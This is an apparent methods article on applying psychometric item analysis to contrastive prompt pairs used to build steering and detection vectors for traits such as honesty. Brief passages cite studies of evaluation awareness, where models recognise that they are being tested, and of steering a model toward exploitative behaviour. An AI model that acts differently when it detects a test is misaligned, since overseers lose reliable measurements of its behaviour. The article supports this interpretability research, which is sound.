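# Screening contrastive prompt pairs with psychometric item analysis before building steering and detection vectors

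## How contrastive pairs become directions, and why they resemble test items

A contrastive pair is two texts, or one text under two instructions, that should differ only in whether some trait is present, such as an honest answer and a dishonest one. Researchers run many such pairs through a language model, record the model's internal activity for each side, and subtract one side from the other. They combine the differences into a single vector, called the direction. Researchers can add the direction to the model's activity while it writes to make the trait stronger or weaker, in which case it is called a steering vector. They can also estimate how strongly the trait is present by measuring how far the model's activity extends along the direction, which is then called a detection vector, or probe.

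A steering or detection vector can only be as good as the pairs used to build it. Researchers in psychometrics, the part of psychology that deals with tests and questionnaires, have worked on a similar problem for about a century. Some of a test's questions are bad, and the person who wrote them usually can't tell which. The methods for finding the bad ones are called item analysis. Much of item analysis, though not all, carries over if we treat each contrastive pair as a question.

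### From a pair of texts to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called its activation at that layer.

Take a pair for honesty. The model plays a seller whose car was in a collision last year, and a buyer asks whether the car has ever had an accident. On the positive side the seller answers, "Yes, it was in a collision last year." On the negative side the answer is, "No, it has never had an accident." A researcher runs both versions through the model and picks one layer and one position, commonly the last token. With $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the two activations, the pair's difference vector is

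$$d = h^+ - h^-$$

Whatever the two versions share, such as the car and the buyer, mostly cancels, leaving the differences between them. Those should include honesty, but they also include the difference between "yes" and "no". A second pair in which the honest answer is "no" would offset that difference, which is the main reason for using many pairs.

Three recipes for turning $N$ difference vectors into one direction are in common use, and Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, put them in one notation. The simplest is to average:

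$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

This is called the difference in means because subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one gives the same vector. Every pair gets the same weight, but pairs with longer difference vectors affect the result more.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. Researchers apply it to the difference vectors and use the first component as the direction. The axis's sign is arbitrary, so they have to check which end corresponds to honesty. PCA can also miss the trait, because the axis along which the differences vary most may not be what they have in common.

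The remaining method trains a linear classifier, often logistic regression, to distinguish positive activations from negative ones, and uses the classifier's weights $w$ as the direction instead of subtracting activations. Logistic regression predicts "positive" for an activation $h$ with probability $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the predictions to the labels.

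Im and Li compared the recipes on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering at the same layer each time and tuning the strength separately for each recipe. The difference in means performed best on all seven. For refusal, it gave the desired answer an average probability of 87.5%, against 79.2% for the classifier weights and 64.5% for the principal component of the differences. They also prove that the difference in means is optimal in the sense that it is the vector $v$ that minimises the average of $\|h^+ - h^- - v\|^2$, the squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. This follows because a mean always minimises average squared error. But the objective depends only on the pairs supplied. If the honest answers are always longer than the dishonest ones, the optimal vector includes the average effect of that length difference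 on the activations.

Steering replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ steers the opposite way. Detection computes the dot product $h \cdot v$ for each token of a new text and treats a high score as a sign of the trait. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AXBENCH*, using two Gemma models and 500 concepts per task. The difference in means was among the best methods for detection, but plain prompting steered better than every method that acts on activations. Their negative examples were ordinary responses to unrelated instructions, not matched to individual positives. The difference in means therefore doesn't require pairs, but item analysis does, because it inspects each pair's difference vector.

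A direction that works well for detection may work badly for steering, and vice versa. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that best separates positive from negative activations from the direction in which an activation must move to change from negative to positive. The two are the same when nothing else in the texts is correlated with the trait, but can differ otherwise. A pair might therefore improve a detector and make a steering vector worse, so any judgment of a pair has to specify which use it applies to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions at a fixed level of side effects, because stronger steering changes more than the target concept.

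The number of pairs used to build a direction varies widely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of whether models recognise that someone is testing them, builds directions from 16 pairs, from four of those 16, and from a single pair. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 per behaviour and *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) about 250 per concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses 500 difference vectors per direction, but these come from five prompt pairs crossed with 100 questions, so the trait itself gets only five wordings. One bad pair makes up a quarter of the evidence in a set of four. In a set of 250 it does little harm alone, but it is hard to spot by eye.

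### The vocabulary of a short questionnaire

Suppose a psychologist wants to measure how outgoing people are and asks them to rate four statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree):

- I enjoy meeting strangers.
- I talk a lot at parties.
- I would rather spend the evening alone.
- I own many books.

Each statement is an item, and each person who rates the statements is a respondent. Outgoingness is the latent trait. Nobody observes it directly, but the answers should depend on it. Agreeing with the item about evenings alone suggests that a person is less outgoing, so the psychologist reverses its scores before adding up the total. Deciding whether agreement with an item counts toward or against the trait is called keying.

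Someone who has never read the books item can tell from the answers that it is bad. If outgoing people own no more books than anyone else, ratings of that item won't correlate with ratings of the others. If the psychologist forgot to reverse an item, its ratings will correlate negatively with the rest. *semanticfa* (2026), which documents a software package for analysing questionnaires, includes the answers of 874,434 people to a 50-item personality questionnaire. Pairs of items for the same trait correlated at 0.39 on average when keyed in the same direction and at −0.34 when keyed in opposite directions, and all 110 oppositely keyed pairs had negative correlations. Pairs of items for different traits averaged 0.02. Even good items for the same trait correlate only moderately, so it takes many of them to measure the trait well.

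Deciding whether to keep an item that correlates weakly with the others in its group takes some judgement. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) works through an example with 31 items for five traits. The analyst deletes an item that has almost no correlation with the others meant to measure the same trait, but also checks how skewed the answers to each item are.

Reliability is how consistently a test would give the same scores if repeated. To estimate it, a psychologist can give the test twice or compare scores from two halves of the items. Construct validity is the evidence that the scores reflect outgoingness rather than something else. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) reviews the classic accounts of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl in 1955 treated it as a process of testing that is never finished, and Campbell and Fiske in 1959 said a measure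 should correlate with related measures and stay distinct from measures of other traits. A criterion is an outside outcome that the scores should predict, such as how many people a respondent talks to in a week.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Ten rewordings of "I talk a lot" would give nearly the same score every time, but they would measure talkativeness rather than a broader trait such as extraversion.

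### Where the comparison fits and where it is loose

| Notion | In the questionnaire | For contrastive pairs | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One statement | One contrastive pair | Good if pairs vary in wording, poor if they share one template |
| Latent trait | Outgoingness | Honesty, as the model represents it | Good in role, though the model may have several such traits or none |
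| Respondent | A person | No natural counterpart; a model, checkpoint or persona can stand in | Loose |
| Response | A number from 1 to 5 | A difference vector with thousands of entries | Loose |
| Keying | Reversing an item's scores | Choosing which side is positive | Good |
| Total score | Sum over the items | Difference in means | Good in form: each item enters once |
| Item-rest correlation | Correlation, across people, of one item with the sum of the others | Item-rest agreement: cosine between one pair's difference vector and the mean of all the others | Similar arithmetic on different data |
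| Reliability | New items of the same kind rank people the same way | New pairs of the same kind give nearly the same direction | Good |
| Construct validity | Scores reflect outgoingness | The direction reflects honesty and not, say, politeness | Good |
| Criterion | Conversations in a week | Detection on held-out cases, or the effect of steering | Good, but the two can disagree |

The biggest problem with the analogy is that difference vectors have no respondents. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, and a correlation is the cosine of two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's average. In a questionnaire, each list has one number per person. A difference vector has one number per coordinate of the activation, so the coordinates formally take the place of people. They are poor substitutes because they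 weren't sampled from a population, so a significance test that assumes independent respondents means little here, and because a few very large ones can outweigh the rest. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) warns of a handful of "rogue dimensions" that dominate the variance of activations. The alternative is to use real respondents, by running the same pairs through many models, checkpoints or personas and reducing each answer to a number.

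Many contrastive pairs can also amount to a single item. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) built directions for evaluation awareness by wrapping identical task texts in 36 combinations of framing, each contrasting "this is a test" with "this is real use" in different words. Two directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two from different framings. A single task text recovered a framing's direction at 0.99. A few hundred pairs that share a framing are therefore like one item asked a few hundred times, as with the ten rewordings of "I talk a lot". But on another team's pairs, whose texts varied more, Noël found that a single pair recovered the direction at only 0.14, even though the halves of the set agreed at 0.93. Those pairs behave much more like the items of a questionnaire, each contributing a little.

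### Three ways for a pair to go wrong

The two sides of a contaminated pair differ in something irrelevant as well as in the target trait. Asked who broke a vase, the honest speaker says, "I did. I knocked it off the shelf while I was reaching for a book, and I'm sorry I didn't tell you sooner." The dishonest speaker says, "Not me." The answers differ in honesty, but also in length and in whether the speaker apologizes.

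An off-construct pair mainly contrasts a trait other than the intended one. For honesty, someone might pair "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with "The capital of Australia is Sydney". This pair contrasts accuracy rather than honesty, because a person who believes the capital is Sydney and says so is being honest.

An anti-predictive pair pushes the direction against the criterion. The simplest case is a pair whose labels were swapped by accident. In a less obvious case, the positive side has the car seller say, "To be completely honest with you, this car has never had a scratch," and the negative side has, "It was in a collision last year." The writer, or more likely the model that generated the pair, labeled the first statement positive because it sounds honest. If the criterion is catching lies in new conversations, this pair raises the honesty score of liars who claim to be honest.

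A careful reader could find contamination or off-construct content by reading only the texts. Whether a pair is anti-predictive depends on the criterion, and a contaminated pair can be anti-predictive, harmless or even helpful.

The effect of bad pairs on a difference in means depends on what is wrong with them. Suppose the good pairs average to $v$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the set is bad. If the bad pairs are good pairs with swapped labels, the new average is $(1-\varepsilon)v - \varepsilon v = (1-2\varepsilon)v$. With a fifth of the labels swapped, the vector keeps its direction and loses 40% of its length, which a larger $\alpha$ can restore. If the bad pairs are pure noise, the average is about $(1-\varepsilon)v$. If they are off-construct pairs that share another trait, with average $u$, the result is $(1-\varepsilon)v + \varepsilon u$, and the direction changes. If every pair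 carries the same contamination $c$, the average is $v + c$, and adding more pairs doesn't remove $c$.

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this one. It covered six behaviours and three open models, with each direction built from 800 pairs, a growing fraction of which were corrupted. Random strings of characters shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction. Swapped labels shortened it much more and changed its direction even less. Pairs for a different behaviour turned the vector toward that behaviour, and steering then also pushed the model that way. Overall, steering mostly kept working until somewhere between 10 and 20% of the pairs were bad. This suggests that occasional bad pairs do little harm, but it is little evidence about contamination that runs through a whole set, because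 the original sets already steered well and the added corruption always left some pairs clean.

### Early evidence that the pairs do much of the work

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues published in 2023, looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without labels for which are which. It appends "yes" to one copy of a question and "no" to another, so that one of the pair is true. It then trains a probe to give the two copies probabilities that add up to one (consistency) and are not close to one half (confidence).

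Burns and colleagues got most of CCS's accuracy by applying much simpler methods to the same pairs, though many readers attribute its success to this training objective. CCS reached a mean accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 69.2% for the first principal component of the pair differences and 69.8% for a version of linear discriminant analysis. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 3 to 5 points.

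There is a reason for the near-tie. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the "yes" and "no" copies along some direction, each centred on zero. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The squared terms measure confidence, since they are large when the scores are far from zero. The last term measures consistency, since it adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs. PCA on the differences finds the direction that maximizes this variance, so it optimizes for roughly what CCS was designed to optimize for. It works here because "yes" is true for some questions and false for others, so truth varies among the differences.

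Schouten and Bloem later repeated the comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that the gap between PCA and CCS depended on which token the activations came from. With activations from the answer word, both methods scored 94% on a set of Amazon reviews and 99% on statements about cities. With activations from the full stop after the answer, PCA dropped to 53% and 51%, close to guessing, while CCS stayed at 93% and 98%. CCS was near chance on two other datasets, and they trace its unreliable results to pairs that fail to isolate a single contrast. The choice of method can therefore matter a great deal, but the better objective helped only where the pairs were sound.

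### What researchers have tried

Researchers who build directions already use several parts of item analysis, mostly under other names. Some teams screen the texts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) uses automatic filters to cut 500 generated pairs to about 165 before computing a vector. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) had four annotators label several hundred generated examples of ambition and envy, and kept those with clear labels.

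Other studies look at the activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that the average cosine among a set's difference vectors predicts how well steering will work, and *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses a similar average to choose the layer. Both averages score the whole set without showing which pairs lowered the score. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to psychometrics by computing split-half reliability for contrastive directions and using it to decide which ones to keep for a steering test. Noël's study is the most closely related. It applies generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that divides the variation in a score among its sources, and attributes 0.8% of the variance in a published type of probe score to the model under study. However, it analyzes framings rather than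 individual pairs.

The most thorough item analysis in machine learning has been done on benchmarks. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) treated language models as test takers and flagged questions whose results correlated poorly with the rest of the test. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions that experts checked had real flaws. That figure can't be assumed to hold for contrastive pairs, which, unlike benchmark questions, don't have many respondents or right and wrong answers by default.

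Selecting better-looking examples doesn't guarantee a better vector either. *Genesis Steering* (2026) chose examples using a score for how likely each was to have been in the model's training data. The score could identify relevant examples, but the steering vectors didn't consistently improve.

Nine searches of preprints and the web on 6 December 2026 found no study that runs a complete item analysis on a set of contrastive pairs, from scoring each pair against the rest to checking whether removing the flagged pairs improves detection or steering. The searches may have missed a study that uses different terms, since people who work on steering vectors rarely call their pairs items.

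## Writing the pairs and checking them by reading

A writer can catch many bad pairs before running any model by planning what the set should cover and then comparing the two sides of each pair as text. The plan also records what each pair was for, which matters once statistical screening removes pairs.

### A table of specifications

Exam writers often begin with a table of specifications, or test blueprint. The rows list the parts of the subject, the columns list the kinds of question, and each cell gives the number of questions to write. Without a blueprint, a history exam tends to have too many questions about dates, because they are easy to write.

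For contrastive pairs, the rows can be facets of the trait and the columns can be situations. Suppose a writer divides honesty into four facets and four situations and produces three pairs for each cell, 48 in all. Later screening deletes 12 of them. This table shows an invented outcome, with the number of pairs left in each cell:

| Facet of honesty | Selling something | At work | Family and friends | An AI assistant describing its own work |
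|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits an unwelcome fact | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Volunteers a fact the listener needs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Admits to being unsure | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrects an earlier mistake | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The set as a whole has lost a quarter of its pairs, but the second row has lost three quarters. The remaining pairs mostly contrast true statements with false ones and barely cover withholding the truth. Screening can easily cause this kind of loss, because a pair that contrasts speaking up with keeping quiet may have a difference vector unlike most of the others, and many screening methods flag such pairs. The writer can see the gap in the table and write new pairs to fill it.

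Each facet should be specific enough to write prompt pairs for. The *Concept gallery* in the documentation for steerkit, a software package for building probes, recommends describing a concept as "uses warm emotional language" rather than "nice". *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* lists 67 behaviours in seven groups. Several of them could loosely be called caution, including refusing borderline requests, inferring harmful intent, suggesting a harmless alternative and hedging numerical claims. The study tested the behaviours in six contexts, from coding to emotional support, with 16 prompts for each. It was designed to measure how steering one behaviour affects the others, but a similar list of behaviours and contexts can supply the rows and columns for a set of pairs.

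### Prompts that give the trait an occasion

The same study set the standard that a test prompt should give the model an occasion to show a behaviour without naming that behaviour. A prompt for refusal, for example, should make a request the model might reasonably decline, rather than tell it to decline. Similarly, a prompt that tests how the model handles ambiguity has to be ambiguous. One of the study's prompts for this is "Book me a flight," which gives no destination or date, so the model has a reason to ask.

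The standard was meant for prompts that test a steering vector, but it is also worth following when writing pairs, because if the word "honest" appears only on the positive side, the difference vector includes the effect of that word. It is hard to avoid naming the trait in pairs made from two instructions, but both instructions can name it, as in "answer honestly" and "answer dishonestly".

The researchers also screened their prompt sets with trial steering runs. Steering a behaviour had to change a judge model's score for that behaviour, and the change had to be more than 1.5 times the largest change in any other behaviour's score. The second condition rejects prompt sets that shift many behaviours together. This screen can't be the first check because it needs a working steering vector. It also accepts or rejects a whole set without showing which prompts are at fault.

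### Holding everything else constant

The basic rule is to write two responses to the same prompt that differ only in the trait. According to steerkit, a probe may learn something other than the trait if the positive responses also differ from the negative ones in topic, length, sentiment and factual content.

Published pairs don't always follow the rule. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example for formality that pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These differ in medium and audience as well as formality. A tighter pair would keep the message and the reader the same and change only the formality. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) comes closer, with 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits, all matched for length, topic and syntax.

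Matching the two sides of a pair usually means adding detail to the negative side. In the broken vase example, the honest speaker confessed at length and the dishonest one said only "Not me." A better pair is "I broke it. I knocked it off the shelf" and "The cat broke it. She knocked it off the shelf." Both sides now include a culprit and an explanation, and neither includes an apology.

What to hold constant depends on the trait. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* describes 994 pairs for conciseness in which the meaning stays fixed and the length varies, so matching them for length would remove the contrast in conciseness.

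Small differences that recur across hundreds of pairs are hard to notice, so it helps to measure them. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They trained a logistic classifier on six surface features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, without showing it the questions. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly and had an AUC of 0.715, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 71.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and hallucinated answers, the AUC was 0.973, largely because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. A truthfulness direction built from those pairs would probably encode answer length to a large extent.

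The classifier also gives each pair a score for how much it contributes to the problem. Let $\Delta z_{i,f}$ be the difference between the two sides of pair $i$ in feature $f$, in standard deviations. Let $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ be the average difference across the set, and $\beta_f$ the classifier's weight on that feature. The score is

$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

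The last factor is 1 when the pair differs in the same direction as the whole set, and 0 otherwise. If correct answers usually contain more negations, a pair whose correct answer has three extra negations scores high on that feature, and a pair whose incorrect answer has them scores 0. The procedure removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC falls to a chosen limit. It then puts back any pairs that don't push the AUC over the limit again. For TruthfulQA, this left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528.

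That removes 314 pairs, some of which may have been good. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so the right answer is often "No, that doesn't happen," and Namjoo and colleagues accept that the negation is often appropriate. Their work is about benchmarks, but the same question arises for a truthfulness direction. If contradicting false beliefs is part of the trait, removing every trace of negation narrows the trait. The table of specifications would show whether the removed pairs came mostly from one facet.

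### Counterbalancing the answers

Some differences can't be matched within a pair, such as the "yes" and "no" in the car seller's answers. Questionnaire writers face a similar problem with people who tend to agree with any statement, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size. If every statement in a questionnaire describes an outgoing person, people who agree with everything will look outgoing. The usual remedy is to have half the statements describe a reserved person, so that agreeing with everything raises the score on one half and lowers it on the other.

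For contrastive pairs, the remedy is to make "yes" the positive answer in half of them and "no" in the other half. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, work out why this succeeds. They write each difference vector as

$$d_i = \pm t + b_i$$

where $b_i$ comes from the behaviour and $t$ is half the difference between the effects of the two answer words. The sign is positive when "yes" is the positive answer. If that holds for a share $p$ of the pairs, the average is

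$$v = \bar{b} + (2p - 1)\,t$$

When $p$ is one half, $t$ cancels out. With a 60–40 split, a fifth of $t$ remains, and if $t$ is five times as long as the behaviour vector $\bar{b}$, that remainder is as long as $\bar{b}$.

Balancing removes $t$ from the average, but individual pairs still contain it. Nguyen and colleagues used sets of about 700 pairs for traits such as conscientiousness, and found that the difference vectors formed two clusters of 350 pairs each, separated mainly along $t$. PCA on a balanced set may well return "yes versus no" instead of the trait. $t$ also lowers every pair's agreement with the average of the others, even if the pair is good. An analyst can estimate $t$ as half the difference between the mean of the "yes" pairs and the mean of the "no" pairs, and remove it before comparing pairs.

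For the same reason, the positive answer in multiple-choice pairs should be A as often as B. It is best to balance the answers within each cell of the table of specifications, because otherwise "yes" might go with one facet and "no" with another. Deleting pairs can upset the balance, so the writer should recount after each round. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related imbalance, the label-outcome confound, in vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures.

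Language models also have answer biases, but they don't share the human tendency to agree. Braun gave five models questions about legal texts in several phrasings. In English, turning a neutral choice between two options into a yes/no question increased answers for the second option, now "no", by 31% to 203%. When the question became "Do you disagree…?", four of the five models still answered "no" more often, although "no" now meant agreement. The bias was therefore toward the word "no" rather than toward disagreeing. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Counterbalancing doesn't require knowing the direction of a bias, but the answer word must have roughly the same effect in every pair.

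### Automated filters

Researchers increasingly have a language model write the pairs, which produces more of them than anyone wants to read. *AutoLexSteer* has the most detailed set of filters for this. Its pairs are lists of clues from which a model has to guess a word. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", both lists contain "money" and "finance". The positive list adds clues such as "teller" and "account", and the negative list adds "bonds" and "reserve". For each combination of words, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists, which then go through four filters:

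1. F1 checks the words. It drops a pair if a clue is one of the two answers or a variant of it, such as "teaching" for "teacher". It also drops pairs with near-synonyms of an answer, pairs with empty words such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. About 18% of pairs fail.
2. F2 asks GPT-4o six yes/no questions, including whether the lists belong to the same subject area, whether the shared clues fit both answers and whether the lists match in style. GPT-4o answers three times, and a pair has to pass every time.
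3. F3 runs the lists through the model that the researchers intend to steer and trains a classifier to tell positive from negative activations. It requires an AUC of at least 0.70 on held-out lists.
4. F4 merges pairs whose positive lists overlap by more than 85%, so that near-copies don't count as separate evidence.

About 130 of the 500 pairs pass the filters. F3 can't be applied by reading alone because it needs activations. It also made the most difference to steering toward the target word, which scored 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2 with all four filters and 0.84 without F3. The score was 1.11 without F2, 1.18 without F1 and 1.26 without F4. However, a classifier's AUC describes a whole collection of lists, and the published description doesn't make clear how F3 picks out individual pairs.

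The filters were designed for nouns, and one of them failed on behaviours. The near-synonym check in F1 stops clues from giving away the answer, but it rejected "truthful", a good clue for the target "honest". The researchers turned that check off for behavioural pairs and kept the rest. Such a filter can do more harm than a careless writer because it consistently removes the most typical examples of the trait. A sample of what each filter rejects is worth reading, as well as a sample of what it keeps.

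A steerkit command runs eight quick checks on pairs of ordinary responses without loading a model. On the package's own refusal set of 100 pairs, it warns that 65% of the positive responses are the sentence "I can't help with that," and that the positive responses average 28 characters while the negative ones average 464. The developers deliberately left in the repetition and the length difference to keep the probe focused. That may be fine for detecting stock refusals, but a direction built from those pairs could respond mainly to short answers or to that one sentence, and miss a polite two-paragraph refusal.

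### Filtering responses by a judge's score

A model told to show a trait doesn't always do so, so the persona vectors method (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) has a second model score the responses. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed this method for seven traits, including sycophancy and impoliteness. They wrote five instructions for each trait and five for its opposite, and had a model answer 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. They kept a response only if GPT-4.1-mini gave it at least 50 out of 100 for showing the trait and at least 50 for coherence. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) also uses a judge to drop responses that are incoherent or don't fit the intended behaviour.

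Both studies average the surviving positive and negative responses separately, which can undo the matching. If the filter removes the sycophantic answer to a question about diets but keeps the candid one, diets appear on only one side and the topic no longer cancels. Item analysis also needs complete pairs, so when one response fails the filter, the writer should drop or regenerate both.

The failures are also unlikely to be random. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classes some traits as intractable because the method yields no usable contrast for them. This sometimes happens because the model refuses to write positive examples. A model might also write mild examples of cruelty but refuse to write severe ones. The pairs would then pass every check while covering only the mild end of the trait.

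The judge can also be wrong. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* compared its judge with one of the researchers, who rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlations ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours, including empathy and detecting harmful intent, passed the team's threshold of 0.70. A researcher should check the judge by hand on the trait in question before relying on a cutoff of 50.

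### Borrowing items from human questionnaires

Psychologists have already written and tested thousands of items for measuring traits, and these could be reused in contrastive pairs. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) uses 140 items from established questionnaires for the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model responded to each item twice, once with instructions to be manipulative and entitled and once with instructions to be honest and cooperative.

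At first the model answered as a person would, with phrases like "I strongly agree", which produced no useful contrast. One likely reason is that such answers differ mostly in the word "agree" or "disagree". The researchers then asked for two or three sentences per item, which worked. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into separate features, and selected the features that differed most between the two sets of responses, instead of averaging the differences into a direction. When they repeated the search with 15 scenarios of their own, the same feature came first, though only two of the top five matched.

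Amplifying the top three features raised the model's score on a separate Dark Triad questionnaire from 2.56 to 3.31 out of 5. On 12 new scenarios about how to treat other people, its score rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Features that the researchers found by searching for words like "narcissistic" also raised the questionnaire score, to 2.96, but not the scenario score, which was 1.33. A model's answers to a validated questionnaire can therefore change without a matching change in its responses to scenarios.

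The features that changed the model's choices reproduced only part of the human trait. They made the model more exploitative and aggressive, but its answers to the two scenarios about deception stayed at the lowest possible score. There were only two such scenarios, but instructions could raise their scores. When the researchers told the model to be Machiavellian, its average over all 12 scenarios was 4.83, which is only possible if both deception scores rose. Anyone who labelled these features "Dark Triad" because of where the items came from would wrongly expect them to affect lying.

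Statements validated on people aren't automatically valid for a model, because the validation is evidence about how answers vary from person to person. If people who agree with one Machiavellian statement tend to agree with another and also cheat more in experiments, the statements measure something about people, but this doesn't show that a model represents the statements along one direction. The model may also have seen the questionnaires in training and may recognize what they test. In this design, the contrast came from the two instructions, which were the same for all 140 items. Noël found that directions depend heavily on the framing and very little on the task inside it, so 140 items under one pair of instructions may amount to far fewer than 140 separate pieces of evidence.

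Questionnaires are still useful for filling in the rows of a table of specifications, since psychologists have thought hard about what a trait includes. The writer can then turn each item into a situation. For example, "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" could become a situation where a colleague decides whether to leave a misunderstanding uncorrected because it helps their chances of promotion.

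### What the text doesn't show

Pairs that look equally good on the page can produce quite different vectors. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a comparison using multiple-choice questions and two open models. The researchers built two vectors from 80 questions each, subtracting the activation for a wrong answer from the activation for the correct one. The model already favoured the correct answers in one set of questions and wrong answers in the other. The two vectors differed, even though the labels meant the same thing in both sets. The contrast between the two answers was also larger when the model gave one of them much more probability than the other. A reader can check that the correct answer is on the positive side, but has to run the model to find out which answer it favours.

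## Scoring each pair against the rest

Good pairs for the same trait should give difference vectors that point in roughly the same direction, so a vector that points elsewhere is a reason to reread its pair. The statistics psychologists use to compare a test item with the rest of its test can measure this agreement. They can also be used to roughly estimate how many pairs are needed for a direction.

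### Item-rest agreement

A psychologist who suspects an item correlates people's ratings of it with their total on the other items. For contrastive pairs, a cosine takes the place of the correlation, and the item-rest agreement of pair $i$ in a set of $N$ is

$$a_i = \cos\Big(d_i,\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_j\Big)$$

The calculation takes little compute because the researcher adds up all the difference vectors once, then subtracts each pair's own vector from the total to get the sum of the others.

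A cosine ignores length, so the researcher should list each difference vector's length beside its score. A very short vector means the model barely distinguishes the two sides, and its direction may be mostly noise. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* recommends dividing each difference vector by its length before averaging, to stop a few long vectors from dominating. This normalization gives all pairs the same weight, and the formulas below assume it.

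It is tempting to compare each pair with the mean of the whole set, since that is the direction the researcher will use. But the whole mean contains the pair. Take ten vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Their mean has length $1/\sqrt{10}$, and each vector's dot product with it is $1/10$, so the cosine is

$$\frac{1/10}{1/\sqrt{10}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

When the mean includes the pair being scored, all ten pairs appear to agree moderately with the direction, although they share nothing. With the pair left out, the cosine is 0, as it should be. Leaving the pair out matters most in small sets, because the false agreement for $N$ unrelated pairs is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.5 in a set of four and 0.06 in a set of 250.

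### What counts as a low score

Psychologists often look twice at an item whose item-rest correlation is below 0.2 or 0.3. Those cutoffs mean nothing for difference vectors, because the normal score depends on how noisy the pairs are. If every two pairs in a set have a cosine of $r$, each pair's item-rest agreement is

$$a = r\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{1+(N-2)r}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{r}$ as the set grows. With $r = 0.1$, a perfectly ordinary pair scores 0.22 in a set of ten and 0.31 in a set of 250. With $r = 0.5$, a score of 0.31 in a large set would be far below the normal 0.71. It makes more sense to look for pairs well below the median of their own set than to apply a fixed cutoff.

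A score as small as 0.06 could easily be chance, because activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) puts the effective number of dimensions in its data at fewer than 100 out of 8,192. Random vectors spread evenly over 100 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.1. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) calculates a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.020 for random directions in 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. A score of 0.06 would be clear agreement by that standard, but the calculation assumes that vectors vary equally in every dimension.

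The researcher can build a better baseline from the pairs themselves by swapping the two sides of each pair with a probability of one half, recomputing all the scores, and repeating this a few hundred times. Random swapping removes any consistent direction but keeps the lengths of the vectors and the dimensions in which they vary, so the resulting scores show what to expect by chance for this set of pairs.

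Balanced answer words also lower every score unless the analyst subtracts their effect first. If the effect of "yes" or "no" is twice as large as that of the trait, an otherwise perfect pair scores only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$.

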